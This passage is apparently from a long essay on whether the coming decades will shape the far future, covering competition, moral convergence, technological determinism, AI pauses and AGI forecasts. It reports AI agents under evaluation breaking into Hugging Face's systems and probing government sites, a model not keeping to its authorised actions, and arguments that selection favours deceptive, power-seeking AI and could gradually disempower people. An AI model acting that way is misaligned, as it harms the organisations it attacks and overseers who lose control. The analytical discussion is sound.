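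How strongly competition selects for values therefore depends on how much holding them makes it harder to compete. An upload that can barely afford to run would have to give up enjoying life, while a civilisation settling galaxies could put it off until later. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that AIs might be equally good at gaining resources whatever they ultimately wanted. If they could also keep their goals intact, competition wouldn't favour any set of values much.

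### AIs that replace people

Similar pressures could act on AI long before anyone uploads a mind or leaves the Solar System. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks points out that natural selection requires only variation, inherited traits, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI meets these conditions because developers build many systems, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that don't sell. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour AIs that deceive people and seek power. He recommends designing AIs with better motives, limiting what they can do, and creating institutions that encourage cooperation.

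But selection by people doesn't have to favour selfishness. People have bred dogs for thousands of years, and most dogs are friendly. An AI that cheated its owners would lose customers if they noticed and could switch. The danger is greater when cheating is hard to detect, or when a careful company loses business to a careless one. Regulation could change which AIs are profitable in a single large market, but restraining armies would require agreements between rivals. Either would have to happen while people still decided which AIs to use.

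Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without any AI seizing it. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and states do so partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, companies and states have less reason to do what people want. The losses also reinforce each other. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to restrain them, and AI-made media could influence what voters ask for.

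Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions wouldn't prevent this. A company whose AI obeyed it perfectly might still have to replace its staff if its competitors had replaced theirs. People would therefore need to secure their influence before AI does most of the work, while employers and governments still depend on them.

Countries that live off oil give some idea of what might happen. Many of their governments repress citizens whose taxes they don't need. Norway's government doesn't, and the country was already a stable democracy when it discovered its large oil reserves in 1969. One country is weak evidence, but it suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when citizens lose economic leverage.

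Human disempowerment also wouldn't determine the end state by itself. The AIs might keep competing, or agree on rules and choose a future together. People would have lost their say in the outcome while it was still open.

### Whether moral reflection would lead to one goal

Even if nobody has to compete, people might choose much the same future after enough thought. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that this future would have to be very particular to achieve most of the value possible. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. A future falls short of this if you should give up a guarantee of it for a 50/50 gamble between the best future and extinction. They admit it isn't obvious that most futures fall far short by that standard.

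They imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people live happy, free lives at peace, on a restored Earth or beyond it if they choose. Its inhabitants could still overlook serious flaws, such as treating digital minds as property or leaving galaxies empty that could have held billions of times as many people. They might also be wrong about what makes a life go well. If only conscious experience matters, a civilisation full of art and friendship might waste resources that could have supported far more bliss, but if other things matter too, a galaxy of blissful machines might be nearly worthless.

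Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how such flaws combine with a model that multiplies several numbers to get the value of the future. Each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five numbers, the average future scores about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand score at least 0.48. Three-quarters of futures score less than about 7% of that 0.48.

This result depends heavily on multiplying the five numbers. If the value of the future were their average instead, the median future would reach about 58% of the one-in-a-thousand score, and mostly great futures would be common. Real lives show both patterns. Severe depression can ruin a life that is otherwise going very well, as multiplying implies, but a dull job usually doesn't, which is closer to averaging.

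Other theories of value don't necessarily make a near-best future easier to reach. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect civilisation confined to the Milky Way achieves only 1 part in 20 billion of the possible value. A limit on how good the future can be helps less than one might expect, because a small amount of suffering could still outweigh the limited good. Moorhouse and MacAskill find one kind of theory that avoids these problems, though they think it has serious problems of its own. It limits the difference humanity can make to the universe's value, and subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit.

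Futures far below the best can still be much better than extinction, a point that is often misunderstood. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* includes the reply that even our own world without its harm and pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, but its joy and freedom would still be real. If people will probably fail to reach the best futures even when they try, they may do more good by making reliable improvements that don't depend on reaching them.

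In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse consider whether people would find the target by reflecting. That would require most people with power to reach the right moral view and be willing to act on it. Many people already agree about the value of health, wealth and freedom. They disagree about facts more than they realise, and superintelligent advisers could settle many of those disputes. Some readers of the paper's drafts thought even a dictator would have a good chance of choosing well under the right conditions.

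MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that different routes lead to the same posthuman future. People can agree on health and wealth now because both are useful for almost any purpose, but their aims may later diverge, just as two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions are close together after 10 metres but may be far apart after 100 miles. Past moral progress is also limited evidence that views will converge, because people who suffered from slavery and discrimination could protest, whereas chickens can't, and companies could design digital minds that never complained. Not everyone will want advice that challenges their values, and politicians already tend to choose advisers who share their outlook.

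Their main argument is that convergence is unlikely whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they do, they may be so strange or demanding that people learn them and don't act on them. If they don't, nothing ensures that people with different starting points and ways of reflecting will reach the same views. Even two people who came to believe that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on which experiences are most pleasant and what kinds of mind could produce them most efficiently.

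This is a good argument against exact agreement, but a much weaker one against rough agreement. It depends on the earlier claim that a slightly wrong answer loses most of the value. *AGI and Lock-in* also allows that all institutions willing to question their values might end up behaving very similarly. In that case, only institutions that refused to ask certain questions could keep different values permanently. The coming decades would then matter because such an institution might take charge during them.

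Trade could make full agreement unnecessary. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as many happy lives as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other galaxies, both groups get nearly everything they want. Some arrangements could satisfy two views with the same resources, for example by creating beings who are both blissful and wise.

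Trade works less well when each side always wants more resources and wants them for something different. Two religions that each want every star for their own god have little to offer each other. Threats could also make trade harmful. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to get resources from people who do. If only a few people hold power, it's possible that none of them holds the right view. Forethought notes that the result of any bargain depends on how much power each side has at the time, so an early change in who holds power could still have permanent effects.

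MacAskill once thought the expected value of the future, if civilisation survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. These arguments led him to raise his estimate to around 10%, and then to lower it to between 5% and 10%. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, he puts the chance of surviving this century at more than 80%. If the true figures were 80% and 10%, removing all risk to survival would increase the future's expected value by 25%, while raising the 10% to 20% would double it. Both figures are personal judgments, and the comparison doesn't show which improvement would be easier to achieve.

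### Whether others would replace us

MacAskill's figure in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, that possible replacements might make preventing human extinction worth 75% less, comes out if two chances are one half each: that another species would rebuild civilisation, and that aliens would settle our region if none did. The region then stays empty in

1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

of cases. If the replacements are k times as good as we would have been, extinction costs 1 − 0.75k times the value of human civilisation.

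| Value of a replacement civilisation | Cost of human extinction |
|---|---|
| Worthless | 100% of the value of human civilisation |
| Half as good as ours | 62.5% |
| Equally good | 25% |
| One-third better | 0% |
| Twice as good | A gain of 50% |

The cause of extinction matters too. A disaster that killed everything on Earth would leave only the aliens to replace us, so preventing it would be worth 50% less rather than 75% less, if the aliens were as good as we are. The calculation doesn't apply to an AI that killed everyone, since the AI would probably replace us itself.

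The time another species would need makes surprisingly little difference, because by Ord's figures a species that took 300 million years to start settling space could still reach about 95% of the volume reachable today. The two probabilities are the weaker part of the calculation. We know of only one species that has built a technological civilisation, and we have no confirmed evidence of any aliens. We can infer little from our own existence about how often such species evolve, for the reason Bostrom gives about evolution's record.

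How good the replacements would be depends on whether values converge. If all intelligent beings that reflect reach the same goal, aliens might use our region about as well as we would, and MacAskill's 75% would be roughly right. If people agree only because they share a human starting point, most replacements might do little that we would value, and extinction would again destroy nearly everything of value. Someone who expects universal moral agreement therefore has reason to think the coming decades matter less, both because bad choices are more likely to be corrected and because others could do well if we failed.

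### What looks fixed and what looks open

Physics limits every civilisation in the same ways, whatever it values. On every route, most of the universe stays out of reach and rapid material growth eventually ends.

Competition would probably determine more of the posthuman future, unless people stopped it. Expansion into space needs only one group that wants to go and that nobody can hold back. Societies that refused to use digital workers would probably fall behind those that used them. If competition continued, a posthuman civilisation would therefore probably be large, efficient and mostly digital.

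A civilisation like that could still be wonderful or terrible. Neither physics nor competition clearly determines who owns the stars, how the owners treat the minds that work for them, or what anyone does with resources they don't need to survive. These outcomes may depend on who holds power when people first settle space and create large numbers of digital minds.

Some questions about the posthuman future have fixed answers that nobody knows, such as whether consciousness makes a mind more efficient. If it doesn't, competition might eliminate consciousness, as in Bostrom's first scenario. People could still decide to protect conscious minds, but they would have to do so before unconscious minds held most of the power.

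## Whether advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone chooses

People can decide how to treat digital minds, or who should own the stars, only if their decisions affect how advanced AI arrives or what happens afterwards. Many people who build AI, and some who fear it, call its arrival inevitable. They may mean that someone will invent it eventually, that its date and its place in the order of inventions are fixed, or that its effects on society are fixed.

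Nuclear weapons show why these claims are separate. After physicists discovered fission in 1938, somebody was probably going to build a bomb. But it mattered a great deal that the United States built one before Germany did, and physics doesn't explain why no country has used one in war since 1945.

Choices in the coming decades would be unimportant for the far future only if AI's effects were fixed. If AI is certain to come and will change society in the same way no matter who builds it or when, people can change only its date, and a delay of a few decades would make almost no difference to the far future. If only the date and the order of inventions are fixed, people can't slow AI down, but they can still influence who controls it and what they use it for. If we know only that someone will build it eventually, people may also be able to influence when it arrives.

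A fixed arrival date for advanced AI could even make the coming decades more important. If AGI were certain to arrive in 2040, people alive now would have to do all the preparation, because no later generation would get the chance.

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely independently of human choices and shapes society more than society shapes it. Because the view combines these two claims, people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

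### Eventual invention

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that people will eventually gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. Extinction, permanent collapse or a worldwide end to research would each stop that development and leave some technologies uninvented.

The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular machines. If nobody funds a particular line of research, people may still reach the same capability by another route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. Sequencing the first human genome, for example, took a project costing about $3 billion. A laboratory can now sequence a genome for less than $1,000, so a government that refused to pay for the original project would only have delayed the result.

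Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to achieve, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop one but never do so, even though research continued in other fields. A lasting ban on AGI would be an example of the second.

Such a ban would have to be extremely reliable. If it had a 2% chance of failing each year, it would have a 45% chance of lasting 40 years, but only about a 1 in 600 million chance of lasting 1,000 years. So a ban could well hold for the coming decades and still be almost certain to fail eventually. If Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right about what makes institutions last, people would probably need AGI to keep a ban in place for a million years.

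The conjecture leaves open when technologies arrive and what effects they have. Bostrom allows that if history ran again, the industrial revolution might happen at a different time or place, or inventions might arrive gradually instead. He also points out that people who gain a capability may use it in different ways or not at all. What they do may depend on the technologies they already have, their laws and culture, and chance.

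### Competition between societies

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe offers a reason why societies might have little choice about using a technology once it exists. He notes that scholars mostly use the term "technological determinism" to dismiss other people's views, and he tries to rescue what is true in the idea. Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at the AI company Google DeepMind.

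Dafoe distinguishes several views that share the name, and he went through them again in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. One is that people build their political aims into technology. The wide boulevards of Paris, for instance, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. Another is that large systems gain momentum. Once Americans had built spread-out cities around the car, it became very expensive to live any other way. A third is that people adopt inventions faster than they can understand them, so the consequences push history in directions nobody planned.

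None of these makes the future inevitable, since different designs or early investments would have led elsewhere. Dafoe's own theory comes closer to making it inevitable. He argues that people can organise their lives however they like until they need resources that others also want. If one society uses a new technology to become richer or stronger, its neighbours have to adopt the technology too or risk losing land, trade or independence. An earlier historian had said that technology opens a door but doesn't force anyone through it. Dafoe replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

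Most societies feel this pressure without losing a war, because their governments can foresee what will happen if they fall behind, and they change course in advance. Dafoe compares these societies to engineers who test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building a plane and watching it crash. This foresight makes the mechanism hard to observe, because a minister who modernises the army may talk about national greatness and never mention a particular threat.

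It may also explain why scholars disagree. Those who study a single invention closely find people arguing about designs, and conclude that human choices determined the result. Those who compare societies over thousands of years find that most of them moved towards more powerful technology. Dafoe thinks both can be right, just as wind and thrown stones explain the ripples on a pond while the Moon explains the tides. People could correctly link the tides to the Moon before anyone understood gravity.

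Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, the government restricted foreign contact and gunmaking. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demanded that Japan open itself to trade, and promised to come back with more ships. Fifteen years later the shogunate had fallen, and Japan's new rulers were soon importing Western science and industry as fast as they could. Dafoe thinks Japan was free to live without modern weapons only as long as stronger countries left it alone.

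Japan abandoned firearms less completely, and was less isolated, than Dafoe suggests. Dafoe says that the Japanese forgot how to make firearms, but David Howell shows in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them against wild animals. In an interview in the Association for Asian Studies' *World History*, the historian Steve Ericson says that since the 1970s few Japan scholars have believed that the early shogunate fully closed the country.

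The central point still holds, because Perry's ships left Japan unable to refuse. But they didn't determine how Japan responded. China had suffered worse a decade earlier, when British steamships defeated it, yet it industrialised far more slowly. Japan also succeeded partly because its economy had grown under the shoguns. Competition can force a society to respond to a technology without determining who will rule or what they will do with their new power.

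Dafoe's mechanism also requires a competitor who won't agree to hold back. The shogun had no way to persuade every industrial country to give up steamships. Only a few companies and countries can build the most advanced AI, so if they all agreed to hold back, no competitor would be left to pressure them into building it, at least until the technology became cheaper. Dafoe adds that military competition has declined in modern times, though fear of falling behind a rival still strongly influences politics.

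He is less of a determinist about the next few years than about history as a whole. In the interview, he says the outcome of a crisis often depends on the ideas and characters of the people in the room. This is partly why he left a research institute to advise the leaders of DeepMind. The belief is convenient for someone who works at a company in the race, but it is consistent with his theory. A bad decision may take decades to cause a competitive loss, and a few years might be enough to settle who controls AGI.

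### The argument that full automation is unavoidable

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the much stronger claim, in *The future of AI is already written*, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses, because physics and economic incentives leave only one efficient path. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but it will still reach the bottom. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

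The argument starts from the idea that people discover the tree of technologies rather than design it. Each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depends on ground lenses, and once people have everything an invention requires, someone soon makes it. Barnett and colleagues estimate from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years of separation, both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

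They then argue that people can hold back a technology only if it has a good substitute. Countries can restrict nuclear power because they can burn coal or gas instead. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop them. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American attempts to control strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years.

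Barnett and colleagues argue that AI capable of doing a whole job has no substitute either. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person to push it, so the number of clean rooms depends on the number of cleaners, whereas robots could clean rooms with no people at all. Firms and countries that insisted on keeping humans involved would fall behind those that didn't. On this view, the only choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. Barnett and colleagues favour hastening it, because they expect it to bring new cures and enormous wealth.

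But that choice is about timing. If people can get cures sooner by working harder, they can also delay AGI. Barnett and colleagues accept that barriers would delay it, but they don't say by how much. A six-month delay would hardly matter, but a 40-year delay would push AGI beyond the coming decades.

Critics have attacked most steps of the argument. Drago observes in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. People often explain this by the Aztecs' lack of draught animals, but Drago replies that they could have pushed wheelbarrows. The Romans made a very durable concrete, but the method was then lost for well over a thousand years. If a society can understand a useful invention and ignore it for centuries, the order in which it develops technology isn't fixed.

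This is good evidence against fixed dates but weaker evidence against eventual adoption, since Spanish conquerors brought carts to Mexico, much as Perry brought steamships to Japan. Drago replies that a claim about what everyone will adopt "eventually" is impossible to test, which is fair if the claim has no deadline. The claim that nobody can hold back a technology with quick, overwhelming advantages is easier to test, but only if we judge the advantages before we know whether people adopted the technology. Drago accuses Barnett and colleagues of judging them afterwards.

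*Water Above the Ocean* accepts that AI progress will come and that technology shapes societies to a large extent, but argues that how it comes still matters. The essay compares the ways Britain's colonies became independent. All of them were going to leave the empire sooner or later, but the Americans fought a war, Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, and in India the process displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands. Those countries are still very different today, and some of the differences go back to how they became independent.

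The most damaging objection to inferring that the coming decades don't matter is that "full automation" describes as little of a future society as "independence" does of India. Every job could be automated in a democracy that shared the proceeds or in a dictatorship that let most people starve, and the posthuman futures that followed might be nothing alike.

Each developer can also be right that others will build AGI if it doesn't, even though all of them together could delay or prevent it. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies are trying to build AGI, and each independently has a 10% chance of succeeding in any year. Someone will then succeed after 2.4 years on average. If one company gives up, the average rises only to 2.9 years. If all five agree to do half as much, so that each has a 5% chance, it rises to 4.4 years. If all five agree to stop, nobody will build AGI as long as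 the agreement holds and no one else tries.

Dotson (2015) studies the social processes that lead people to believe they can't avoid a technology. This belief can help make the technology unavoidable. If each of the five companies is sure the others will continue, none has much reason to stop, even if all would prefer to.

### Simultaneous inventions

Much of the case for fixed dates comes from inventions that several people made independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them. Barnett and colleagues cite Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, who found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886 on different sides of the Atlantic, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, whose lawyers filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They also quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that discoveries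 by only one person were the exceptions that needed explaining.

These cases show that inventions rarely depend on a single genius. If Bell had never been born, people would still have had telephones. But a list of inventions can't include the ones nobody made, so these cases don't show that every possible invention arrives on time.

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for an apple in a tree with 1,000 apples. On average, 368 of the apples are touched by one person each, 184 by two people and 61 by three. Merton had studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which two people had made 179 and three people had made 51, which is quite close to Price's model. But in the model, nobody touches another 368 apples. Simultaneous discovery could therefore be common even if people were missing more than a third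 of the discoveries available to them.

Someone will probably pick those apples later, so the model is consistent with eventual invention, but it gives less support to the idea that the date is fixed. Chinese printers, for example, had movable type about 400 years before Gutenberg. It had much less effect in China than in Europe, partly because Chinese writing needs thousands of different characters.

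If researchers chose which possible discoveries to pursue at random, and an average of five people tried for each one, fewer than 1 in 100 would go untried. In practice, researchers pursue the discoveries that look most promising. Several of the world's richest companies are trying to build AGI, so if it is within reach, somebody will probably build it soon. But that depends on how much effort people are making, which governments could change.

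Dafoe thinks the timing of AI breakthroughs depends mostly on the cost of computing. The main ideas for training neural networks existed long before computers were fast enough to make them useful. Once computing became cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so someone was bound to notice that the ideas worked. This explains why nobody could have had modern AI in 1980 and why its discovery was hard to prevent by 2015. It also suggests that a government could intervene in the training of the most advanced models, since only large organisations can afford it.

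### Technologies that people have held back

Katja Grace argues in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that people give up valuable technologies more often than determinists suppose. AI Impacts, the research group she co-founded, has studied such cases. American regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have blocked or abandoned nuclear power. Scientists have done little to test ways of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. In the 1970s, biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species, then resumed them under safety rules.

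Grace also questions whether rivals must race. A country has a strong reason to build a bomb before its enemy does, because it expects to survive having one. If AGI would probably kill whoever built it, building it first would be no advantage. Racing makes sense only for people who think the danger is small, or that they would handle it better than their rivals.

Barnett and colleagues find human cloning the hardest case to explain, because nobody is known to have cloned a person since scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. They reasonably argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. Most of Grace's cases have the same limitation. A country that tested a streptococcus vaccine, for example, would have saved lives without gaining power over its neighbours.

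Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, and they don't clearly support the determinists, because people failed to prevent their invention but have limited their spread. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa built some and then dismantled them. Many other countries have the money and scientists to build a bomb but have chosen not to, because of treaties, pressure or the protection of an ally.

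Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes something similar for AI. He argues that superhuman AGI is "far from inevitable", since governments have already limited nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. He is concerned with systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent at the same time, and would not stop all AI research. Developers could still build tools with one or two of these properties, such as an AI that finds new drugs but can't act without human direction.

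The main measure would be a legal limit on how much computation anyone could use to train or run a single AI. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments could track the chips and require built-in security features that enforce the limit. Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for harm caused by the most dangerous systems, so victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. Safer systems would be exempt.

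Governments can monitor chips more easily than ideas, but a fixed limit on the computation used to train AI would weaken as developers found better methods. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard was halving about every eight months. At that rate, developers could do as much under the limit after four years as they could have done with 64 times the computation at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would affect more companies and be harder to enforce.

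History therefore gives good reason to think that people could delay AGI by years, and perhaps by decades, but much less reason to think that they could forgo it forever. People have never kept up a ban for generations on a technology with benefits as large and quick as those they expect from AGI.

### Changing the order

Even if people will eventually invent everything, they may be able to choose what to invent first. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. He called this differential technological development.

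Suppose that a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and a defence against it in fifteen, and that each year in between carries a 2% risk of an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 9.6%. If people develop the defence three years earlier, the risk falls to 4%. Delaying the dangerous technology by three years while work on the defence continues has the same effect, but delaying both by three years leaves the risk at 9.6%. In every version people get both technologies if civilisation survives, but a shorter gap between them makes survival more likely.

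Dafoe gives the seatbelt as an example. Someone could have thought of strapping a person into a fast vehicle before the car was invented, so manufacturers could have had seatbelts ready from the start. Other examples are vaccines developed before an outbreak and clean energy sources that replace dirty ones.

Drago emphasizes the example of renewable energy. Governments and investors supported solar and wind power for decades before either could compete with coal, and both are now cheap. He says that renewables produce close to half of all electricity, though the energy research group Ember put their share at about a third in 2024. The example shows that deliberate effort can bring a technology forward, but also that such effort can come late, since people had already been burning coal on an industrial scale for two centuries. If AGI could do permanent damage within a few years, a substitute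 that came decades later would be no use.

Dafoe supports differential development but thinks it is hard to find two practical paths and then predict which will turn out better. Anyone who could reliably see the next practical step in a technology could probably make a fortune from it, so investors are likely to be looking already. Predicting the results is harder still, because each invention leads to others.

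Effort on safety may also achieve less than it seems to, because someone else would have done the work anyway. Researchers worried about AGI helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI to give answers that people rate highly. It made chatbots safer, but it also made them useful enough to sell. Dafoe suggests that without those researchers, companies might have found the technique about two years later because their products needed it. Safety work is therefore most valuable when commercial demand wouldn't produce it in time. His example is research on AIs that hide their real aims, a problem that may become serious only when the systems are already powerful.

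Drago thinks the order matters for jobs too. As long as many people have wages to spend on tools that help them work, companies have a reason to make those tools. If AI replaces enough workers first, that market shrinks and full automation becomes harder to reverse. Barnett and colleagues would say that full automation will happen eventually, whichever comes first. They could be right, but the order would still matter if people used the extra years to secure a share of the wealth and a say in government.

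### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies slowed some of their work. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days later it began to release its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

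OpenAI went further in September 2026 by pausing training of its latest models. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in tests.

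These decisions contradict the idea that a leading company can never stop. But OpenAI had its own reasons to stop, because a company whose AI attacks other organisations may face lawsuits and lose customers. A determinist could say that it was repairing a faulty product. A determinist would find it harder to explain a company giving up a model it could safely sell in order to give the rest of the world more time to prepare.

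Competition also limited what companies would promise. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The mechanism Dafoe describes thus affected even a company that takes the risks seriously. Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, within days of OpenAI's September pause (*Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 9to5Google, September 2026).

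In January Amodei had called humanity's passage through this stage inevitable. In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues for slowing it down. These positions are consistent, because AGI could be bound to come while people still influence when. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and global cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026), but neither company promised to slow down alone.

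Governments could make such a slowdown apply to everyone, but so far they haven't. President Trump said that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, September 2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It might make AI safer, but its controls and audits don't set a pace for development.

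The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but neither has agreed to limit what it builds. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the two countries would set up a channel for discussing AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Similar talks came before most nuclear treaties, though many other talks led to nothing.

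Short pauses could be valuable, even though two weeks is only about a thousandth of the next 40 years. In the example where each year without a defence carries a 2% risk, shortening that period by two weeks would reduce the risk by nearly 8 in 10,000, which would matter a great deal to anyone who cares about the far future. But every leading developer would have to pause, because a pause by only one company may not delay AGI at all, and work on the defence would have to continue. OpenAI's September pause covered "evaluation" of its most capable models as well as training, so it may have held up some safety research too.

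Although the pauses don't show that anyone could delay AGI for decades, they do show that companies can stop and restart their most important projects within weeks, so people have at least some control over when it arrives. To learn whether a delay of decades is possible, we would need to see the leading American and Chinese developers stop together, with each able to verify that the others had stopped, and stay stopped even when one of them could gain a lead by restarting.

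## Whether the next 20 to 40 years will bring change that rapid

The view that the coming decades will decide the far future depends on AGI arriving by about 2066 and on technology then changing very fast. These are separate forecasts, and someone could accept either one and reject the other. If AGI comes in 2150, people alive then will make the important decisions about it. If it comes in 2040 but takes a century to transform the world, people in the coming decades will make only some of those decisions.

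### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts of AGI are hard to compare because forecasters define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports on a panel surveyed in April and May 2026, uses a demanding definition. AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

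The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the even-odds date is in the late 2050s. (Medians from a group don't strictly multiply, so these numbers are approximate.)

AI Impacts published its fourth survey of AI researchers in September 2026, although the 1,580 respondents had answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), they gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the equivalent date was 2061. But when AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098.

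A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* suggests possible reasons for a gap like this. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, which may have made respondents think harder about obstacles. A gap of 56 years is still very large, which suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind.

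It is also unclear which way the sample is biased. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. But AI Impacts thinks its survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research.

The forecasting site Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, a system must pass cognitive and robotics tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human. The median forecast was mid-2030 in February 2025 and October 2032 in Metaculus's list of questions on AGI from July 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the robotics requirement could make passing harder than doing remote office work. But a system could also pass without being able to complete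 long projects or make discoveries. The forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI.

Some bloggers and researchers expect AGI sooner. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance by 2034 of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and a 75% chance by 2045. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects an AI that can fully automate AI research even earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi implies that the group now gives this at least even odds in 2027. He puts the chance below 50%, but unless someone slows development, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

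| Forecast | What has to happen | Even chance by | By 2046? | By 2066? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, as Zvi describes it | AI can fully automate AI research | 2027 | Yes | Yes |
| Metaculus | One system passes a set of cognitive and robotics tests | 2032 | Yes | Yes |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | Yes | Yes |
| AI Impacts, tasks | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | Yes | Yes |
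| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outperforms top professionals in non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 | No | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 | No | Yes |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 | No | No |

These dates can change quickly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that researchers at the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025, and that two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. In most of these forecasts, AGI is more likely than not to arrive within forty years, but the institute's experts give about a 40% chance that it won't arrive in the coming decades.

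### A century of progress in a decade

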